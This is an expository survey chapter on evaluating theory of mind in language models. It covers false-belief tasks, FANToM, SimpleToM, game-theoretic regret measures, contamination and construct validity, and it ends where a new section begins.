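# Evaluating theory of mind in language models beyond static tests

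## Theory of mind and the question-and-answer tests given to language models

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others, and to use them to predict or respond to their behaviour. David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in 1978, in a paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability, and developmental psychologists soon built experiments to find out when children acquire it. Researchers have since given versions of these experiments to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The ability matters in practice because an assistant that loses track of what its user already knows will explain the wrong things, and a program that passes messages between colleagues must track who has heard what.

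Most of the tests consist of a short story and some questions about it. Researchers have reported many scores and argued at length about what the scores mean.

### The Sally-Anne task

The best-known story is from a 1985 paper by Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her marble?

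She will look in the basket, because she did not see the move. She now has a false belief, one that differs from the facts. To answer correctly, a child has to set aside their own knowledge that the marble is in the box and answer from what Sally knows. Young children find this hard. In an older version of the story, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in one cupboard and his mother puts it back in another. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) recount in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* that none of the 3-to-4-year-olds in the original sample pointed to the correct cupboard, against 57% of the 4-to-6-year-olds and 86% of the 6-to-9-year-olds.

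One right answer is weak evidence, since there are only two containers and a child could guess. Experimenters also ask where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, which catches children who have not followed the story. They also use a true-belief control, a nearly identical story in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so she should look in the box. Anyone who assumes that the character is always mistaken will pass the original test and fail the control.

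The task also extends to beliefs about beliefs. "Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is a first-order belief; "Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket" is second-order, and further levels are possible. *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues, 2018) presents matched stories of each kind for computers, in which Anne moves milk from a fridge to a pantry. In the second-order story, Sally leaves, and Anne moves the milk and leaves too. Sally then comes back and sees where the milk is, so her belief is true, but Anne does not know that.

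| Question | Sally watches the move | Sally is away | Sally returns after Anne has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was the milk at the beginning? | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Where is the milk really? | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| Where will Sally look? | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Where does Anne think Sally will look? | pantry | fridge | fridge |

The neural networks of 2018 failed this set. One of them often did well on the second-order question and badly on the first-order one, although people find the second-order question harder. Nematzadeh and colleagues suspected that this was because the second-order question has the same answer in both false-belief stories (the bottom row of the table), while the first-order question does not (the row above). When they changed the data so that the first-order answers matched as well, which made some of them wrong, the network's median accuracy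 rose to nearly 100%. It had learned which answer goes with which type of story. Most of the later debate has been about whether newer and far larger models do something better than this.

### Early results with large language models

Almost every test since then has kept the same format. The tester gives the model a fixed text and a question, often with a choice of answers, and compares the reply with a key. The score is accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. These tests are static because nothing the model says changes what happens next. Static tests are cheap to run and repeatable, and researchers can compare a model's results directly with those of children or adults.

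*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) started the current debate by comparing language models with children on 40 false-belief tasks. Half of the tasks followed the Sally-Anne pattern. The other half used a container with a misleading label: Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", cannot see inside, and reads the label. The model then had to complete one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam would tell a friend she had found. Each task came with three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four stories, and a model had to get all 16 completions right to solve it. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies. It solved 90% of the container tasks and 60% of the Sally-Anne tasks. The comparison with six-year-olds is rough and, if anything, understates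 the model's performance, because studies of children rarely score so strictly.

GPT-3-davinci-003, an older model, solved 90% of the tasks in the first version of the study. Its score fell to 60% when Kosinski reworded the items after reviewers' comments, and to 20% when he added the controls. GPT-4's score fell much less, from 95% to 75%. Much of the older model's apparent success therefore came from something other than tracking Sam's beliefs.

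Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had reached that conclusion about GPT-3.5 by changing small details of Kosinski's stories. In separate versions, the bag is transparent, Sam cannot read, or a trusted friend has told her to ignore the label. In the most extreme version, Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself. Each time, the model still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", with a probability between 87% and 98%. In a Sally-Anne story where Mark moves the cat, the model even answered that Mark himself believes the cat is in its old location. Ullman also found that an accidental double space changed the answer to one of the other prompts.

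Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine knows that 5 × 5 is 25 but cannot do 213 × 261, nobody would average the two results and conclude that it has mostly learned to multiply. Kosinski replied that a handful of examples from two of the 40 tasks is little evidence of how often a model fails, and that the model might simply not understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) give some support to this second point in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. They altered the transparent-container story step by step and found that models often went wrong because they missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. A wrong answer about Sam's belief may therefore come from a gap in knowledge about plastic bags rather than a failure to reason about beliefs, which makes the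 test harder to interpret.

A model's answering habits can make its score too high or too low. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a broader set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests, but did poorly at detecting faux pas, which are hurtful remarks that speakers make because they don't know something. Follow-up tests traced the poor result to GPT-4's extreme caution about committing to a conclusion. LLaMA2, a weaker model, beat people on faux pas, apparently because it tended to treat characters as ignorant regardless of the story.

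The strongest claim for the models concerns nested beliefs. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) tests models and people on seven stories written for the study. Each story is about 200 words long and comes with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. The paper counts the reader's own mental state as the first order, so its orders 2 to 6 are orders 1 to 5 in the usual count for Sally-Anne stories. GPT-4 outscored people on order 6 by 92.9% to 82.1%, but people outscored GPT-4 on order 5 by 98.2% to 82.1%.

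The headline finding that GPT-4 exceeds adults at the deepest level is weaker than it sounds. Each level had only 14 statements, which the models answered under four slightly different conditions. The difference at the deepest level was not statistically significant, though people's lead one level down was. For the human score, Street and colleagues had 29,259 people judge one statement each and took the majority answer to each statement. A majority answer is usually more reliable than a typical individual's, so the test does not show how GPT-4 compares with one ordinary reader.

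Researchers can also look inside a model while it answers. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, working mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model. They found a group of attention heads, the components that carry information between words, that track whether a representation still matches the current state of the world. The same signature appeared in tasks about outdated photographs, which don't involve anyone's beliefs, and in tasks not written in natural language. The model may also do something specific to beliefs, a possibility Sahin and colleagues leave open, but answering a Sally-Anne question seems to depend in good part on detecting that a record is out of date. This bears on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure.

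### FANToM

By late 2023, researchers had responded to the criticisms with harder tests. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023), one of the most careful, replaces stories with conversations. Conversations seldom include the kind of remark narrators tend to make, such as "Carlos did not see this", which reveals the answer.

FANToM has 256 conversations, all small talk among characters who come and go, and about 10,000 questions. In one of them Kailey leaves to get coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally about her new dog, a golden retriever. Kailey returns and the talk moves on. Everything said in her absence is information she lacks, and the questions all turn on who knows it. There are six types:

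- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (free answer)
- The same question with two options: Kailey believes it is a golden retriever, or Kailey does not know.
- List everyone who knows the correct answer to "What is the breed of Linda's dog?"
- For each character: does this person know the correct answer? (yes or no)
- Given the fact that Linda has a golden retriever, list everyone who knows this.
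- For each character: does this person know it? (yes or no)

Kim and colleagues made the wrong answers to the belief questions share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so that matching words leads a model to the wrong answer. Their main measure is the "All" score, which credits a model for a piece of information only if it answers every type of question about it correctly. They reason that anyone who has worked out what Kailey missed should be able to say so in any format, and they call success on some formats and failure on others "illusory" theory of mind. When comparing models with people, they left out the free answers, so "All" covers five types of question in that comparison.

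| Percent correct, short conversations | Belief, two options | List who can answer | List who knows the fact | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), told to reason step by step | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL, trained on other FANToM conversations | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 53.7 |

People's scores barely change from column to column, while GPT-4's fall sharply. When GPT-4 had to find the relevant passage in the full conversation, its "All" score dropped from 12.3 to 4.5. The same version of GPT-4, run again in October 2023, scored only 4.1 on the short conversations. Step-by-step reasoning helped unevenly. Across models, it mostly reduced the error of listing people who did not know, but often increased the error of leaving out people who did. More reasoning does not reliably help newer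 systems either. Van Duijn and colleagues describe work from 2026 in which accuracy on three other static tests tended to fall as the models reasoned at greater length.

A 2026 rerun tested newer models on a sample of 174 of FANToM's 870 question sets. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. Scores have risen very substantially in under three years, though the comparison is not exact. The rerun used a language model to grade answers, whereas the 2023 study used text-matching rules. And if the newer models reasoned before answering, as current models usually do, GPT-4's 26.6 is a fairer baseline than its 12.3.

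The remaining gap of 20 points to the human score of 87.5 is uncertain. The human score comes from 11 student volunteers who together answered 32 question sets and got 28 entirely right, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 95%. The "All" criterion was also easier for the students to meet, because Kim and colleagues did not ask them the yes-or-no questions. People probably still outperform these four models on FANToM, but it is hard to say by how much, and several of the models already have stronger successors.

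The newer models did much better when choosing between two options than when listing everyone who knew something. Some of their errors were of the same kind as older models'. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, said that Nathaniel knew a story about volunteering in Ecuador, though another character had told it before he arrived. Other errors came from excessive caution, much like GPT-4's trouble with faux pas. GPT-5.5 did not count a character as knowing something he could infer from a remark he heard, because nobody had stated it outright.

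At least one answer marked wrong may have been right. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present. Elena leaves. Later Nina comes in and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin thinks Nina knows about the tradition. According to the answer key he does not, because Nina was absent when he described it. The model answered that he does, because he seems to have taken her for Elena. The rerun's author conceded that this answer is not obviously wrong. A commenter went further, arguing that the key is based only on who was present in the conversation, whereas the model may have been following who Collin thinks he is talking to. On that reading, the model did track beliefs, but from a different account of who was in the room. The rerun's author agreed and suggested that evaluators using tests of this kind should also examine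 the reasoning behind an answer.

The confusion probably comes from how Kim and colleagues made the conversations. A language model wrote them, and the instruction for bringing in a character always had that character "come back", which would explain why Nina announces a return. Human checkers removed about 8.6% of the question sets as erroneous, but evidently missed some doubtful ones. A few bad items made no difference when models scored 12, but they matter more for models scoring in the sixties and above, particularly when one disputed answer makes the whole set count as wrong.

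### What the format leaves out

In every test so far, the model is an observer that reads the whole conversation, including the part Kailey missed, and then answers questions about her. Kim and colleagues designed their test this way to guarantee that the model has information the character lacks. A participant, by contrast, knows only what has reached it, has to infer what the others know from limited evidence, and may itself hold the false belief. It may also have to keep making these inferences throughout a long conversation, or across several.

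The model's answers have no consequences in these tests. A model that correctly says Sally will look in the basket doesn't have to decide whether to tell her the object is in the box, and it can't see how she reacts or ask her a question when it is unsure. The tests therefore measure literal theory of mind (predicting or reporting what someone believes) but not functional theory of mind (choosing actions that suit a particular partner).

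Another problem is contamination, where test items or close relatives of them can end up in a model's training data. The classic stories and their answers are all over the internet. Kosinski guarded against this with new stories written in August 2021, just before the cut-off for the models' training data. Street and colleagues kept their items out of the 2024 preprint for the same reason, but the journal version (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) includes them in the supplementary material, so newer models may well have been trained on them. FANToM has been public since 2023, and all the models in the rerun are more recent. There is no evidence that they were trained on it, but if they were, 67.4 would be too high.

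The bottom row of the FANToM table gives some idea of how much training on similar items can raise scores. Flan-T5-XL, a small open model, scored 0.1 on "All" before training on FANToM and 53.7 afterwards, on topics it had not seen. That is twice GPT-4's best score. Writing new items helps for a time. Van Duijn and colleagues describe ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that are hard for models. GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on these stories, but training on them then raised accuracy by around 27 points. Ullman had foreseen that any systematic supply of test items could also serve as training data, and that a model trained on enough of them would pass whether or not it had the ability being tested.

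Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, proposed moving the tests to three settings where models are used. The first is the personal assistant, which has to infer from a few messages what a particular user knows and wants. The second is a team of agents, which are language models that take actions over many steps. Each agent runs inside a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control code, and often has information the others need. The third is a simulated social network whose accounts are run by language models, where one account's posts become part of what the others believe.

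## Predicting what others do and acting on the prediction

A child who predicts that Sally will look for her marble in the basket can presumably also use that prediction to trick Sally or to help her find the marble. Psychologists seldom check this, because people tend to reason consistently about a situation. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that testers cannot assume the same consistency in language models. A model may correctly predict someone's behaviour when asked, then fail to use the prediction when it has to act. If so, a high score for literal theory of mind (predicting behaviour) is a poor guide to functional theory of mind (acting on the prediction), and testers need to measure both in the same situation.

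### Literal loss and functional regret

Riemer and colleagues define the two measures for a game in which the model plays a number of rounds with a partner. Literal loss is the distance between what the partner did and what the model predicted:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Literal}}(s_1,\hat{\pi}^{-i},\pi^{-i},T)=\mathbb{D}\big(\phi(a_1^{-i},\dots,a_T^{-i}),\;\phi(\hat{a}_1^{-i},\dots,\hat{a}_T^{-i})\big)$$

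- $i$ stands for the model and $-i$ for its partner or partners.
- $s_1$ is the starting situation and $T$ the number of rounds.
- $\pi^{-i}$ is the partner's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses moves, and $\hat{\pi}^{-i}$ is the model's approximation of that policy.
- $a_t^{-i}$ is the partner's move in round $t$, and $\hat{a}_t^{-i}$ is the move the model predicted.
- $\phi$ converts moves into whatever the tester wants to compare, such as beliefs, goals or simply the moves themselves.
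- $\mathbb{D}$ is a measure of distance. In the experiments below it is the percentage of moves the model predicted wrongly.

Functional regret compares rewards instead:

$$\Delta_{\text{Functional}}(s_1,\pi^i,\pi^{-i},T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{i*}-r_t^i\right)$$

Here $\pi^i$ is the model's policy, $r_t^i$ is the reward it earned in round $t$, and $r_t^{i*}$ is the reward it would have earned in that round with the best possible policy against this partner. In complicated tasks, where nobody knows the best possible policy, testers can compare total rewards instead. These rank players of the same game and partner in the same order as the formula would.

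The second formula contains no prediction, so a player can reach zero regret by learning which of its own moves work best, without any description of the partner's mind. Riemer and colleagues accept this and use "theory of mind" to name a capability, regardless of how a system achieves it.

### A partner who always plays Rock

Suppose the partner plays Rock in all 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and a win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Playing Paper every round earns 100 points. A player who picks at random is equally likely to win, tie or lose each round, so their expected score is 0 and their expected regret is 100, or 1.0 per round.

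Riemer and colleagues ran this game with partners who always made the same move (Rock, Paper or Scissors). They also ran a simple program that starts without knowing the rules and keeps a table of what each move has earned.

| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B (2023) | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
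| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct (2023) | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B version (2025) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

The last column is calculated from the first. A player who predicts the wrong move and plays the winning reply to it will either tie, for a regret of 1, or lose, for a regret of 2, which averages 1.5. Llama-2 70B predicted wrongly 3.2% of the time, so if it had always played the winning reply to its prediction, its average regret would have been 3.2% of 1.5, or 0.048. Its actual regret was 20 times as high and statistically indistinguishable from that of random play.

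The way Riemer and colleagues obtained the predictions makes this gap look wider than it probably was. They had the model continue a written record of the game in which every earlier line reported the same move by the partner, so a text-predicting system could complete the next line by repeating the pattern. When they asked Mixtral for the prediction in an ordinary question, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%, and its regret when choosing moves in the same format was 0.881. Part of the gap therefore came from the difference between continuing a text and answering a question about it. The result still supports the view that a model's answers need not come from one line of reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that Mixtral "knew" what its partner would do.

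Llama-2's play is sensible against a skilled stranger, because choosing the three moves equally often is the game's Nash equilibrium and no opponent can exploit it. Against someone who has played Rock fifty times in a row, however, it gives up a point per round to guard against exploitation that doesn't seem likely. Riemer and colleagues grant that equilibrium play is the right standard in a closed system of AI agents, but assistants mostly deal with people, who don't play optimally.

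Mixtral's results in a coordination game also count against this defence. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players earn points only if they choose the same option, though each prefers a different one. Being predictable helps both of them, so a player has little reason to randomise. With a partner who always makes the same choice, random play would give an average regret of 4.25 points per round. Mixtral's regret was 2.055, about half the random level, and the proportion was similar in rock-paper-scissors.

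Low regret isn't always desirable, however. People will want a model to adapt to them when they work together, but not to exploit them when their interests conflict. Riemer and colleagues see this as another reason to measure the ability.

The third game in the study, the prisoner's dilemma, is less informative when the partner's move is fixed. Defecting earns 10 points instead of 8 against a partner who cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 against one who defects. It is the best reply to both, so the player doesn't need to predict the partner's move. Riemer and colleagues propose a way to check whether a task requires adaptation. They take the best reply to one randomly chosen partner, use it against another, and calculate the average regret. With fixed partners, rock-paper-scissors scores 1.0 on this check. The prisoner's dilemma would score 0, and a model's regret in that game may reflect a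 reluctance to defect.

### Telling the model what its partner will do

Riemer and colleagues tested whether poor play came from poor prediction by giving models the predictions. They first gave Mixtral its own forecasts, 92% of which were correct. Its regret was 0.643, but acting on the forecasts would have reduced it to 0.119. They then told a newer model, Llama-3 70B (2024), the move its partner was about to make, along with the payoffs and the record of earlier rounds. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors fell from 0.444 to 0.238, and to 0.153 when the prompt also stressed earning as much as possible. The tabular learner had even lower regret without any such help.

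A player who has been told the partner's next move has nothing left to infer about the partner, so any remaining regret must come from something other than weak theory of mind. Riemer and colleagues attribute it mainly to trouble reasoning over long records. They tested this explanation by removing parts of the prompt.

| Llama-3 70B, told the partner's move and to maximise its reward | Rock-paper-scissors | Prisoner's dilemma |
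|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and record of play | 0.153 | 0.767 |
| Payoffs only | 1.275 | 0.206 |
| Record of play only | 0.103 | 0.241 |

The prisoner's dilemma results fit their explanation, since a shorter prompt helped, but the rock-paper-scissors results do not. Without the record, the prompt was short and Llama-3 only had to find the winning reply in a list of nine outcomes, yet it did worse than random play. The moves in these runs had neutral names (J, F and B), so knowing the usual rules didn't help. Llama-3 seems to have found the winning move by seeing what had won before, and to have failed when it had to work the move out from the payoffs.

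So regret can come from weak theory of mind, a poor memory for long texts or an inability to read a payoff table. Without controls like these, a tester can't tell which is the cause. Changing the prompt didn't reliably lower regret. Three worked examples of good reasoning brought Llama-3's regret in rock-paper-scissors down to 0.121, close to the tabular learner's, but similar examples tripled its regret in the prisoner's dilemma.

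### Reasoning models and newer runs

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 in the table above, a mid-sized model trained to reproduce a larger model's step-by-step reasoning, shows the opposite pattern to Llama-2. It beat the tabular learner at rock-paper-scissors while predicting only 63.7% of its partner's moves, and it would have done far worse had it acted on those predictions. Riemer and colleagues wonder whether training for reasoning damages the ability to predict. Alternatively, the model may simply have repeated whichever of its own moves kept winning, which is enough against a partner who never changes but not against one who reacts. Against a tit-for-tat-style partner, whose moves depend on the model's own, its regret in rock-paper-scissors was 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the tabular learner.

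These models are all well behind today's. The most similar tests of newer models use harder opponents and compare the models with people. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had models play 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of 15 programs, and compared the results with existing data from 411 people who had played the same programs. Some programs followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the opponent's previous move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1, all from 2025, beat these rule-following programs more often than people did, mainly because they found the pattern sooner. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex rule.

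GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, won less often as the game went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't interpret the game record as it grew longer. Poor long-context reasoning therefore probably explains some failures in repeated games, though no longer those of the strongest models in games of this length.

It doesn't explain every failure. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) showed models only the last ten rounds. In one of their games, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk, and an adaptive program plays an employer who chooses whether to inspect. On a scale from 0 to 1, people earned an average of 0.545 per round and GPT-4.1 earned 0.371. GPT-4.1 shirked in 95% of rounds, a pattern that an adaptive employer easily learns to punish.

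When Sohail and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, its earnings rose to 0.556. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model also earned much more with the same instruction, even though Gemini's predictions were worse than chance and DeepSeek's were no better than chance. The instruction may therefore have helped mostly by getting the models to vary their play, rather than by getting them to act on their predictions. Without being told to predict, GPT-5 (August 2025), which reasons before it answers, did about as well as people.

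GPT-5 also did better than people at rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned zero, one or two steps ahead about their opponent. Its lead was largest against the most sophisticated program. But the comparison favoured the model because people had three seconds per move and no written list of earlier rounds.

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a false-belief test adapted so that a model has to choose an action instead of describing what someone believes. It covers 28 models released since May 2024, and the best are nearly perfect when they can reason first. Failing to exploit a partner who never changes now looks like a weakness of older or smaller models. However, *EnactToM* (2026) reports that leading models still answer questions about beliefs far better than they act on those beliefs when working in teams.

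### Knowing that Mary doesn't know

A model's predictions can also be inconsistent with each other when it takes no action. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) show this with *SimpleToM*, a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

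| Percent correct | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

A score of 15% is too low to come from guessing. GPT-4o usually judged Mary as if she knew about the mould, although it had almost always said that she didn't. Reasoning step by step helped only somewhat. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step and concluded that her neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control, without considering that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

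Gu and colleagues call the first question "explicit" theory of mind and the other two "applied". The applied questions still test literal rather than functional theory of mind, because the model says what Mary will do in a static test. *SimpleToM* therefore reveals an inconsistency within literal theory of mind, much as FANToM did by asking for the same information in several formats.

The question about reasonableness is the hardest to interpret because a model that answers "no" may be judging the purchase by the fact that the chips are mouldy, rather than by what Mary knows. Gu and colleagues found that people were more consistent than models across the three questions, so the wording is unlikely to fully explain the models' answers. The question about what Mary will do doesn't have this ambiguity, so its scores are better evidence of a gap.

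Reminding a model of its answer to the first question often helps a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on what the character will do rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, and its score on reasonableness from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o's scores rose to 82.8% on what the character will do but only 42.2% on reasonableness. These models could often use the information but didn't do so unprompted. However, the reminder also suggests to the model that the information matters, and the test is partly meant to measure whether the model recognizes this without help.

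In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) set out two explanations of the gap. Models may lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to behaviour, or they may have the ability but fail to use it under ordinary conditions. To compare models and tests, they define the gap as a difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}}(\mathcal{M},\mathcal{B})=\text{acc}(\mathcal{M},\mathcal{B}_E)-\text{acc}(\mathcal{M},\mathcal{B}_A)$$

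Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{B}$ is the test, $\mathcal{B}_E$ and $\mathcal{B}_A$ are its explicit and applied questions, and "acc" is the share of questions the model answers correctly. A gap of zero can mean that a model does equally well or equally badly on both kinds of question, so Saxena and colleagues also report the two accuracies.

On *SimpleToM*, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recognised the character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, and adding brief training on a related question and its answer raised it to 69.7%. This suggests that much of the failure came from the model not using an ability it had. But showing the model a solved example in its prompt, which raised its behaviour score to 66.0%, cut its score on reasonableness from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues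 conclude that a missing ability may still account for some of the errors.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. Across three small open models, it ranged from 21 to 72 points on *SimpleToM* but only from about −1 to 9 points on OpenToM, a set of longer stories. On DynToM, which follows mental states as they change, one model did better on the applied questions. Baseline scores vary too. Gu and colleagues had measured the same Llama model at 54.6% on reasonableness, more than twice the later figure, perhaps because the two teams extracted answers differently. These differences are a reason not to treat the *SimpleToM* gap as a fixed property of language models.

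*Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (2026) tests whether models can predict a character's next action from what the character knows. It reports that most leading models performed close to chance, far below people. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect scores in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*. The results may differ because of the tasks, the models or the amount of reasoning allowed, so neither result is a safe summary of the field.

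Even for a model that only gives advice, testers need to measure the kind of advice it will give, because people who ask for advice usually want a recommendation as well as a prediction. A store manager who asks whether a customer behaved unreasonably needs the answer to the third question about Mary, and GPT-5's 98.5% on the first question did not guarantee that it would answer the third correctly. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction is enough for some uses, especially where the model has information that the human decision-maker lacks.

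### The same answers for different reasons

Riemer and colleagues care about what a model does, regardless of how it does it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think researchers should care about both. When people observe an action, they use some computation to infer the mental state behind it. A tester can ask whether a model infers the same mental state as a person would, or whether it uses the same computation to do so. Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over whether models "have" theory of mind comes from confusing these two questions. Studies that report success mostly compare answers, while those that report failure use altered stories to probe the computation.

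The mirror test illustrates the difference between passing a test and having the ability it is meant to measure. An animal or child with a red dot on its forehead looks in a mirror, and touching the forehead is supposed to show that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. The test might still be a good one for children, who have no such program.

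Construct validity therefore depends on who is taking the test. Hu and colleagues point out that a model may correctly predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen merely because forks are usually in kitchens. It may also fail a harder version of the test because of an auxiliary demand, which is something the task requires besides theory of mind, such as following a long text. Llama-3's trouble with the payoff table is a clear example. Hu and colleagues recommend that testers list such demands, add controls for them, and measure how well people do instead of assuming perfect scores. People also do worse on some of the altered stories that cause models to make mistakes.

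The computation matters in practice because nobody can test every social situation. If a model applies one general account of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, success in one situation is a reason to expect success in another. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues looked for such an account in GPT-4o by testing for three properties of a theory (*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, 2026). They ran the experiments in November 2024 on a version of the model from May 2024.

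To test whether GPT-4o's predictions were coherent, the researchers described a character standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The character has beliefs about the contents and likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container the character would open in each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, preferences and actual contents. Its predictions agreed better with a set of rules that weighs beliefs, desires and effort together than with simpler rules such as "always choose the nearer container". This suggests that GPT-4o had a theory of mind, but the task is easy because the nearer container is the right answer in 85% of cases.

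To test the second property, abstractness, Muchovej and colleagues rebuilt the task around a film festival, with one film starting in 5 minutes and another in 90. Romance and action films replaced apples and oranges, and waiting replaced walking. Every case in one task had a counterpart in the other, so a model with a general theory should give matching answers, and the correlation between the two tasks should be close to 1. The correlation was 0.48 for predicted actions. When GPT-4o had to infer the character's beliefs and desires from an action, it was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires.

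The last property was consistency within a single task. Muchovej and colleagues told GPT-4o what the character had done and asked what the character must believe or want. When they then gave GPT-4o that belief or desire, it often failed to predict the action it had just explained. GPT-4o also failed a stricter check based on Bayes' rule, under which it should judge a mental state more likely the more strongly that state would have led to the observed action.

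The consistency result is the most damaging of the three. The mismatch between the tasks may not be a fault, since someone might happily walk 50 steps for a favourite fruit but refuse to wait an hour and a half for a favourite film. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with rules rather than people, so we don't know how close to 1 a person would come. The consistency check compares GPT-4o only with itself, so it doesn't depend on how anyone weighs walking against waiting. However, it covers only one model, which was superseded long ago. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to do no better, but such expectations can quickly go out of date, as the results from the games above show.

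Researchers can also study how a player chooses moves by fitting candidate explanations to those moves. Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to find short programs that predict each player's next move in rock-paper-scissors. The simplest program that predicted people's moves well tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The equivalent program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a table of what the opponent tended to play after each previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept a larger table. None of these programs modeled the opponent as reasoning about the player. By this account, the newer models beat people by keeping better statistics, without needing second-order beliefs.

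Sohail and colleagues reached a different conclusion about GPT-5, whose moves best fit a model of a player who reasons about the opponent's reasoning. The two studies used different opponents and compared different explanations, so they could both be right. Even the best-fitting explanation can match behaviour poorly. For GPT-4.1 in the inspection game, it was a simple learner that went to work in 59% of rounds when simulated, while GPT-4.1 worked in 5%. Wang and colleagues describe their programs as hypotheses about behaviour and do not claim that they show what happens inside the models.

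A player can beat many of these opponents with just a table of their past moves, and beating one who always plays Rock takes even less. Low regret in such a game is therefore good evidence that a model can adapt, but weak evidence that it attributes beliefs to anyone. Riemer and colleagues suggest moving to games such as Hanabi, in which players cooperate and can see everyone's cards except their own. A Hanabi player has to work out why a partner gave one hint and not another. Testers can ask what each player believes about its own cards and compare the answers with the team's score.

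## Tasks that require a model to shape or infer one partner's beliefs

Several recent experiments give the model a partner with beliefs and goals, which a partner who always plays Rock doesn't need. The experimenter knows exactly what these beliefs and goals are because a program computes them or a script fixes them. The model has to change what the partner believes or work out what the partner wants, and the experimenter can check whether it succeeded.

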